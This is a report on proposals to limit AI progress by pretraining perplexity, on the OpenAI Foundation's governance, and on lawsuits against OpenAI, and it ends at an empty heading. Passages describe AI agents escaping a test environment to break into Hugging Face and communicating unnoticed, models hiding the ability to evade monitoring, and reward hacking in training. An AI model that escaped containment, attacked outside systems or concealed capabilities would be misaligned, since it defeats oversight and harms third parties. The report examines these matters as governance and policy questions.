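In November 2026 AI companies began to argue publicly about a different measure of progress, a number called perplexity. On 22 November *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed it as a shared measure. AI developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed limits of this kind a week later, with safeguards required before each increase.

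Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model works through the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose the text is three tokens long. Model A gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities of ½, ¼ and ½, while model B gives ½ to all three. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token:

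- Model A: (0.693 + 1.386 + 0.693) / 3 = 0.924
- Model B: (0.693 + 0.693 + 0.693) / 3 = 0.693

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, which is about 2.5 for model A and 2 for model B. On average, model B is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because a model learns to predict text during pretraining, the first stage of training.

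Overfeed.news lists scores on OpenAI's test text of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model with the mathematical results. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in the range from 0.70 to 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, model A predicts about as well as GPT-4, and model B is already in that range.

Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier pace but less than five months at the later one, so a limit there could soon take effect.

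Pachocki argues for using perplexity because a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, while the techniques that developers add afterwards mostly harness them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, acknowledges that perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Perplexity cannot fall indefinitely, because no model can predict text perfectly, and Pachocki lists its unknown minimum among the measure's difficulties. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity would apply to a laboratory that found a way to train a better predictor on the same computers.

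### Progress that perplexity misses

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but he described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems by being rewarded for good results.

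His evidence compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. The scores below come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and the losses come from the blogger 极客慢生活's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
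| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models also improved from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss.

The examples show that perplexity can miss a great deal, but they come from a period when OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly despite being almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the progress in between. But pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, as Raschka (2026) also concluded from OpenAI's figures in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A limit would therefore slow progress more now than it would have in 2024.

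In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used perplexity and release date to predict how 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, scored on a capability index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. Progress at fixed perplexity was therefore 52 per cent as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

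Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress if the same pattern holds for the leading laboratories, which he considers far from certain. The effect could be smaller, because a capped laboratory would move staff and computers from pretraining to reinforcement learning. It could also be larger, because developers of downloadable models often train them on the output of stronger models, and a cap on everyone would slow the improvement of those stronger models too. Kaplan is right that perplexity cannot be the only limit, but slowing progress by even a quarter would be substantial.

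OpenAI's test text is its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that newer models might score well because their developers had trained them more heavily on code. Ivanov's study also helps address this concern, since he got much the same result when he measured perplexity on web pages and other text.

### How a laboratory could score badly on purpose

Kaplan's second objection is that a laboratory could easily make a model's loss worse by changing how it trains the model, without making the model weaker. Under a perplexity limit, companies would benefit from making their models look less capable than they are.

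Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. A less obvious version would work almost as well. Suppose a developer trains model B to give a probability of one in a billion to a kind of token that makes up 1 per cent of the test text. Each of those tokens then contributes 20.7 instead of 0.693. B's average rises from 0.69 to 0.89, slightly better than GPT-4's score, although B predicts everything else as well as before.

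Scores can also differ without any cheating, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −ln(p) add up to 90 for each. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the scores are 0.90 and 0.69. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit than OpenAI's for this reason. A fairly simple solution is to divide the total by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Ivanov adjusted his figures so that the choice of tokens made no difference.

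Catching deliberate cheating requires auditors. Larsen and colleagues suggest that they could read a laboratory's training code and data, and give a model some extra training to see whether hidden abilities appear. They expect auditors to notice blatant tricks, but it could be unclear whether some choices count as gaming. For example, a laboratory might have a good reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could also change its score. The risk of gaming is a strong objection to letting companies report their own scores. It is a weaker objection to a limit that independent auditors enforce, although those auditors would need access to some of the companies' most valuable secrets.

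### Whether a limit would make training riskier

The third objection is that, according to Kaplan, the laboratories would put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. He thinks this carries more risk of producing models that act against their developers' intentions. A badly designed training task can reward cheating. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

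Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with two tasks supports the prediction if the same computers and researchers can do either pretraining or reinforcement learning, because restricting one would then free resources for the other. But reinforcement learning builds on what a model learned in pretraining, so a cap on pretraining might make further reinforcement learning less productive. Laboratories also relied heavily on reinforcement learning before anyone proposed a cap. Kaplan's figures show how much reinforcement learning can achieve, but not how much a cap would increase its use.

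Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning and similar methods to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could help build more capable systems under the same cap. They also worry that laboratories would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, so progress could jump if a company broke the limit or someone stole the methods. They still support the proposal because they want AI progress to slow down now and think improving an imperfect standard would be easier than creating one from nothing.

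Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. A model might hide its ability to evade monitoring, and to measure the speedup, a company would need to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI. By contrast, two auditors measuring the perplexity of the same model on the same text should get the same number.

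That advantage would not help in deciding whether to raise a limit. Pachocki would keep each limit in place until the ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone", such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Larsen and colleagues note that he does not specify who would judge whether a milestone had been reached. Any laboratory held back by the limit would benefit from an early finding that the new monitoring worked, as OpenAI would once have benefited from an early finding of AGI.

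## The OpenAI Foundation: a charity whose wealth is the company's share price

Since October 2025 a charity called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI's business and owned a large part of it. Almost all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so how much it can spend on its mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity depends on how much profit investors expect the company to make. The charity can stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous product, but doing so could make its own shares worth less.

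### What the charity owns

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The business became a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of it.

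According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. It received a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion. Its power over the board comes from a special class of stock, so it could apparently sell its ordinary shares without losing control.

Since then, new investment has reduced the Foundation's percentage of the company but raised the value of its stake. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, calculated that if all the money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3 per cent but rose in value to about $190 billion. In November OpenAI raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, below the $1.4 trillion it had first sought (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25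 Trillion Valuation*). On the same assumption, the Foundation now owns about 22 per cent of the company, worth roughly $276 billion.

The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. The warrant pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6 per cent a year. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation receives. OpenAI did not disclose the exact formula when it announced the warrant. In its tax filing, the Foundation valued its rights to OpenAI shares, presumably this warrant, at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, in addition to $140.2 billion of shares (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026)).

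A warrant of this kind rewards risk. Suppose one strategy is certain to multiply the share price by nine, while another has an even chance of multiplying it by 16 or leaving it unchanged. The safe strategy is better on average, because the risky one multiplies the price by only 8.5. But the warrant pays out only if the company chooses the risky strategy and it succeeds. The effect may be modest, because the Foundation's ordinary shares are worth much more than the warrant, but this is an odd incentive for a charity that is supposed to keep a company from taking reckless risks.

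### Whether 26 per cent was a fair share

Under the old structure, OpenAI capped its investors' profits, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit gave up more than $250 billion when the caps ended. He cites Matt Levine's estimate that the caps would have limited investors to about $272 billion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $728 billion under those caps, compared with $260 billion from a 26 per cent stake.

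The Foundation does better with shares if OpenAI is only moderately successful, with a total below about $368 billion. (This leaves out the warrant and the claims of later investors.) Above that it does worse, and it gave up most of the money it would have received if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. That is also when AI would probably have changed the economy most, and when the rest of humanity might most need a share of the profits.

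Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that OpenAI answered complaints about the 26 per cent by pointing to the warrant. The Delaware attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal and did not object to it. The Foundation can also use its shares to pay for grants now, while profits above the caps might have taken many years to arrive. Not For Private Gain calls the restructuring a major loss for the public but accepts that it lets the charity start spending sooner.

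### From the share price to patients

OpenAI argues that its commercial success serves its mission. Taylor (2025), the chair of its board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the better the company does, the more the Foundation's shares are worth and the more it can spend on philanthropy. The Foundation has promised an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which means helping society cope with the risks of AI. If OpenAI's share price doubles, the Foundation can in principle pay for twice as much medical research, but several other things have to happen before that leads to cures.

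The Foundation first has to turn its shares into cash. Its $25 billion commitment is about 9 per cent of its stake at November's valuation, but would be 45 per cent if the share price fell by 80 per cent. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, therefore wants the Foundation to diversify, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). But OpenAI's share price has roughly doubled since the restructuring, so selling half the stake then would have forgone a gain of about $70 billion. The Foundation could borrow against its shares instead, but if the price fell, a lender might demand repayment when the shares would raise less cash.

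The Foundation then has to give the money away, and no law makes it do so quickly. American private foundations generally have to pay out 5 per cent of their assets a year, which would be almost $14 billion for a stake of $276 billion. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, despite its name, so the rule does not apply.

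The Foundation's early grants were tiny compared with its wealth. It gave away $7.5 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025, the latter roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned at the end of that year. In March 2026, Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. That is ahead of schedule if approved grants count as investment. But at $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion, and OpenAI declined to give the Chronicle of Philanthropy a timetable.

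The slow pace is partly reasonable, because a charity that tried to give away $14 billion in its first year would probably waste a lot of it. The Foundation announced its first senior hires only in March. However, Not For Private Gain points out that Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, grants to prepare society for AGI are worth much more now than in ten years.

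Some grants may also replace money the company would have spent anyway. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain note that other partners, including Amazon and Microsoft, appeared to pay from company funds. Much of the other giving has little to do with disease. In October, for example, the Foundation announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits working in community services, the arts and journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

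Medical grants still have to lead to treatments. The Foundation plans to fund research on Alzheimer's disease, open health datasets and work on neglected diseases that kill or disable many people. It could make a large difference by paying for the long prevention trials that Budish and colleagues found drug companies avoid, and for trials that test old drugs for new uses, which are part of the Alzheimer's plan, because a charity does not need a patent to recover its costs. Most experimental treatments fail, though, and a successful one might not reach patients for a decade or more.

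Many patients may then have to wait because of the price, as happened with Gilead's hepatitis C drugs. The Foundation could reduce this risk by making affordable prices a condition of its grants. OpenAI's share price barely reflects whether any of these later steps has succeeded. For example, it might not change if the Foundation's money paid for a cheap Alzheimer's cure.

### When caution costs the charity money

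If the Foundation delayed a new model because it could help someone build a biological weapon, and OpenAI's share price fell by 10 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $27.6 billion on paper, more than its whole commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. A director could sincerely believe that releasing the model would do more for the mission, because the money would fund research. Directors could make the same argument in almost every dispute between safety and profit, and it would become stronger as the company became more valuable.

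Safety sometimes supports the share price, since a serious accident could bring lawsuits and drive customers away. But if a model caused $500 billion of damage and courts made OpenAI pay $20 billion, the share price would reflect only the $20 billion.

Access to OpenAI's models creates a similar conflict. OpenAI could give its best medical models to hospitals in poor countries, or keep its prices low so that more people could use its products. Either might serve humanity but reduce the value of the Foundation's shares. The Foundation's grants could have the same effect, because it plans to support independent safety testing, which might reveal faults in OpenAI's products.

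### What the attorneys general required

The two attorneys general made OpenAI accept conditions intended to keep financial interests from influencing safety decisions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has the fuller list. The table compares the main conditions with what OpenAI had done about a year later.

| Condition | After about a year |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | Still in force |
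| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | In the company's charter, but critics doubt that directors follow it |
| The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model | The committee had formally requested two delays |
| A second Foundation director must stay off the company's board within a year | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No public sign of staff dedicated to oversight |
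| The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | No report by early September 2026 |
| The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or mission | No known case |

The rule on safety is stricter than an ordinary PBC's duty to balance several interests, because it forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests at all. It does not cover access or prices, so OpenAI's directors may still weigh profit when they decide who can afford its products. The rule's scope also depends on what counts as a safety issue, and Not For Private Gain criticises OpenAI for not publishing its interpretation.

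The Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board. He is not on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see its papers. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for delays twice, had caused others by requesting more information, and had met no resistance.

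These conditions are easier to enforce than the mission of an ordinary PBC. MPower's students had no right to sue its directors, but in Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California can also take disputes under the memorandum to a court in San Francisco. Its attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review a change of control or mission, but he would have to go to court to stop the change.

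Neither state set a test for whether humanity is benefiting. The memorandum requires the company to demonstrate its progress in the annual report, but lets it choose the evidence. OpenAI could report how many people use its products or how much the Foundation has given away, both of which are large and easy to count. Not For Private Gain want the report to cover harder matters, such as when the safety committee has intervened and what it knew about past incidents.

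### Two boards with mostly the same people

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and the business advance together. Shared directors will also learn about problems sooner than outsiders would, because they attend the company's meetings. But Kolter attends as an observer without being a director of the company, so the Foundation could get the same information with less overlap.

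The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in late 2023, and its safety committee has since delayed models. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, therefore goes too far in calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). However, Altman was soon back in charge, and OpenAI has said so little about the delays that outsiders cannot tell whether the committee prevented something dangerous or asked for a few more days of testing.

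In May 2026 critics wrote to California's attorney general about the lack of independent oversight. That October they published *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard on the first year based on news reports, OpenAI's announcements and documents from Musk's lawsuit. They judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined about six weeks before the deadline, and the two directors appointed in July sit on both boards. The scorecard also cites court documents showing that Altman had stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI, which could affect his judgment whatever the Foundation owned.

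The scorecard is harsher on safety, but some of its evidence is weaker. One of its criticisms is that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, OpenAI described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2024 return, it described the mission only as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But these are descriptions on a tax form, and the memorandum left the mission in the nonprofit's legal charter unchanged. Dropping the words about financial return is at least as revealing as dropping "safely", because the charity now depends on a share price. The scorecard's summary also suggests that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but according to its details, the four were dissolved over roughly two years.

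The Hugging Face incident is more serious evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. In May, staff had noticed agents communicating with one another but had not understood what it meant. The incident showed that monitoring was poor, but not that directors had put profit before safety. OpenAI says the safety committee is overseeing its investigation, but the public does not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and without staff of their own they depend on the company to tell them what is going wrong.

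### How the Foundation differs from other endowed charities

OpenAI's defenders can fairly reply that every endowed charity depends on its investments. A hospital charity has less to spend after a stock market crash, but that doesn't make raising share prices its mission. Some foundations also control a single large company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, for example, controls a maker of diabetes and weight-loss drugs and uses the wealth to pay for research and global health programmes. But critics of OpenAI told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants.

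Control matters because it lets a charity's own decisions change the value of its investments. A university with 1 per cent of its endowment in OpenAI would barely notice if the company delayed a model, and would have no say in the delay. The OpenAI Foundation makes that decision and bears more than a fifth of the cost to shareholders. A charity's large stake may help by giving the guardians of its mission a reason not to waste investors' money, which Fried and Reiter worry such guardians will do. But the larger the stake, the more the charity loses when its guardians have to order a necessary delay.

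The Foundation could reduce the conflict by gradually selling its ordinary shares while keeping the special stock that gives it control. If it had sold 90 per cent of its stake, a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost it less than $3 billion. But it would miss most of the gain from any future rise, and the nine shared directors would still have duties to the company.

Some critics prefer the precedent of California's nonprofit health insurers, which became ordinary companies in the 1990s. The charitable money went to new foundations with separate boards, such as the California Endowment. These foundations were independent of the insurers but had no control over them. OpenAI's first proposal was similar in that respect, since it would have created a separate charity with no explicit role in AI safety, as Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025. A third possibility is to divide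 the Foundation into two charities. One would hold the shares and make grants, and the other would appoint the company's directors and run the safety committee. The second would lose nothing by halting a release, but it would need a source of income that OpenAI could not cut off.

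## Lawsuits over OpenAI's mission and safety promises

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million, asked a federal court to undo the organisation's conversion into a business. He accused two of his co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, of taking a charity's assets to enrich themselves. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the court dismissed his claims in May 2026 because he had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. In November, California's attorney general and four nonprofits filed suits over what OpenAI did and what it told the public. Those suits do not depend on whether it betrayed its mission.

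### What Musk said OpenAI had promised

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is property that its holder must use for a stated charitable purpose. If a donor gives a hospital $1 million to build a children's ward, and the hospital accepts the money on those terms, it cannot spend the money on a car park. His other claim, unjust enrichment, applies when someone unfairly keeps a gain made at another's expense. If the hospital's director sold the land set aside for the ward to his own company at half price, a court could make him hand over the profit.

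Goldman (2026) sets out two questions in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The first was whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a trust. The second was whether, if so, Altman and Brockman had broken it by restructuring OpenAI so that the nonprofit's board no longer had sole control of the business.

Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes the 2015 messages that Musk relied on. Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they should discuss governance first, because he did not want to fund something going in "the wrong direction". Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it "widely to humanity". Musk's lawyer argued that Musk had given the money on the condition that OpenAI kept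 to this mission. Musk also said that the mission included open-source AI, which anyone could inspect and use.

Altman and OpenAI replied that they had never promised to keep it a nonprofit for ever, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their lawyers said the donations came without conditions, so there was no trust to enforce. They also said Musk had supported creating a for-profit subsidiary. By 2017 the founders agreed they needed one to raise enough money, but they fell out over whether Musk would control it. He left the board in February 2018.

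The messages show that Altman planned in 2015 to start a nonprofit, but they don't clearly show a promise never to change it. The quoted words don't cover what should happen if the research turned out to cost billions. They are incomplete in the way Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, and the two sides wanted the court to fill the gap differently.

An email that Musk sent his co-founders in 2017, quoted by Deseret News (2026), could help either side. He wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit, and that otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". The email suggests that nonprofit status mattered to him, but also that he may not have believed his co-founders had already firmly committed to it.

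OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth roughly $200 billion, which made the nonprofit one of the best-funded charities in the world. This is good evidence that the charity did not end up poor, but weaker evidence against the charge that OpenAI abandoned its purpose.

### The $150 billion claim

Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The Decoder (2026) put the claim at $134 billion. Either figure is more than 3,500 times what he had donated, because he sought the defendants' alleged gains, a remedy called disgorgement, rather than the return of his gifts. For example, a trustee who takes $100 from a charity and uses it to buy a lottery ticket that wins $1 million may owe the charity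 the whole million.

The lottery case is simple because the charity's money paid for the whole ticket. But Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and employees did years of work after Musk left, so a court would have had to estimate how much of the company's $852 billion value came from the charity's early money, research and staff. Musk wanted a sum equal to about 18 per cent of the company's total value. The nonprofit owned more than a fifth of OpenAI, so it would also have borne part of the cost of any payment the company made.

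Musk also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit structure. The judge was holding a hearing on possible remedies when the jury returned its verdict.

### A verdict about dates

The nine jurors took less than two hours to agree unanimously that both claims had been filed too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the final decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted their finding at once and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. She said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

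The verdict form, which The Decoder reproduced, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether a charitable trust existed or whether anyone had breached it. They also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had lost any right to complain by trying to hire its staff for a rival business.

Musk said he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when time ran out is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. By early December 2026, the press did not appear to have reported any ruling on an appeal.

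### When a donor knows enough to sue

Musk had three years to sue and did so in 2024, so his claims were on time only if that period began in 2021 or later. The period generally begins when the person suing knows of the wrong or should have discovered it.

| What Musk knew or could have known | Last year to sue if the clock started then |
|---|---|
| 2017: he demands a commitment to stay a nonprofit | 2020 |
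| 2018: he leaves the board | 2021 |
| 2019: OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft invests | 2022 |
| Late 2022: he realises, by his account, that OpenAI has broken the trust | 2025 |

There was nothing to sue over in 2017 and 2018, because OpenAI was still only a nonprofit. But the email shows that Musk was already watching for a move away from that structure, which makes it harder to believe that he missed the significance of the change in 2019.

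Musk said the breach became clear only with Microsoft's $10 billion deal, after which the business was "the main thing" at OpenAI. This is a reasonable way to think about gradual change. Many charities own businesses, and a museum can open a shop without betraying its purpose. It may betray that purpose if it moves its curators into the shop and closes the galleries, but this may not happen on any single day.

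When a charity drifts slowly from its mission, it can be hard for a donor to sue at the right time. Suppose a charity promises affordable medicine and then raises its prices by 10 per cent a year. A donor who sues after the first increase will probably lose, because one small increase proves little. After seven years prices have almost doubled and the case is much stronger, but the charity can argue that the donor should have seen the problem years ago and has sued too late.

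Time limits on lawsuits still have a purpose. Witnesses forget, and investors need to know that a company's structure will not be undone by a lawsuit ten years later. Without a limit, a donor could also wait to see whether the organisation became valuable before deciding to sue. By the time Musk sued, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and employees had built careers there.

A more exact promise would have made it easier to identify when the time limit for suing began. If OpenAI had agreed in writing never to own a for-profit subsidiary, Musk would have known of a breach in 2019. If it had agreed that the nonprofit would always own more than half of the business, the date of the breach would have been later but just as clear.

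### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

A company's shareholders can sue to protect their investment, but a charity has no shareholders. The people it is meant to help are often too numerous or too loosely defined to act for themselves, and if anyone could sue a charity, it would spend much of its money on lawyers. The law therefore usually leaves enforcement to the state attorney general. In California, that official has the main responsibility for supervising charitable funds, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*.

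Donors usually give up control of their gifts, but one who attached specific terms can sometimes sue to enforce them. That is why so much of the trial concerned a few old messages. If Musk's gifts had no such terms, he had no more right than anyone else to enforce OpenAI's purpose.

An attorney general may prefer not to sue, which is the weakness of relying on one. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked the court to remove him from Musk's case after Musk named him as a party, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He argued that the federal court had no jurisdiction over him and that Musk had stated no valid claim against him. Later that year he and Delaware's attorney general negotiated conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. Outside groups could press him to act but could not take over his role. The campaign group Public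 Citizen had called on him to investigate OpenAI's nonprofit status, and a coalition that included the San Francisco Foundation wanted him to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to other nonprofits.

A rich donor may be more willing to fight, but may also have other motives. Musk had founded a competitor, xAI, the year before he sued. OpenAI argued that he wanted to damage a rival. The judge, speaking without the jury present, called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building a for-profit company in the same field. Musk could have been right about the charity whatever his motives, but they are a reason not to rely on donors who can afford a three-week trial to enforce its purpose.

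The judge repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety. She said a federal court might one day hold a trial over whether AI damages humanity, but "that is not this trial". Within six months, two groups of plaintiffs had brought cases about AI safety in a state court in San Francisco.

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI and its Foundation over the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. He sued under California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a whole community, such as polluting a river. He did not use the law of charitable trusts.

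The deception claim compares what OpenAI told people with what it allegedly did. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, under strict control and with constant oversight. Bonta alleges that in reality it:

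- deliberately removed or left out safeguards when it trained and experimented with models
- broke its own internal policies
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped from the testing environment

He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it has refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

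OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

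A judge can compare OpenAI's statements with its monitoring logs, internal policies and staff messages without deciding what would benefit humanity. Bonta's best point is that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later, which is hard to reconcile with constant oversight. But the exact wording of the assurances will matter, because a statement about safeguards in ChatGPT might be true even if OpenAI switched off similar safeguards in its experiments.

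Other laboratories having the same problem does not make OpenAI's statements accurate. It may help the company more against the nuisance claim, because a court could consider whether better containment was feasible. Bonta described the legal principle as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The parties will probably disagree about what counts as "proper", since no testing environment is perfectly secure.

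Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings (the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November, but OpenAI told Reuters that it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards (Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). The timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the pause.

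### Four nonprofits and the companies' own warnings

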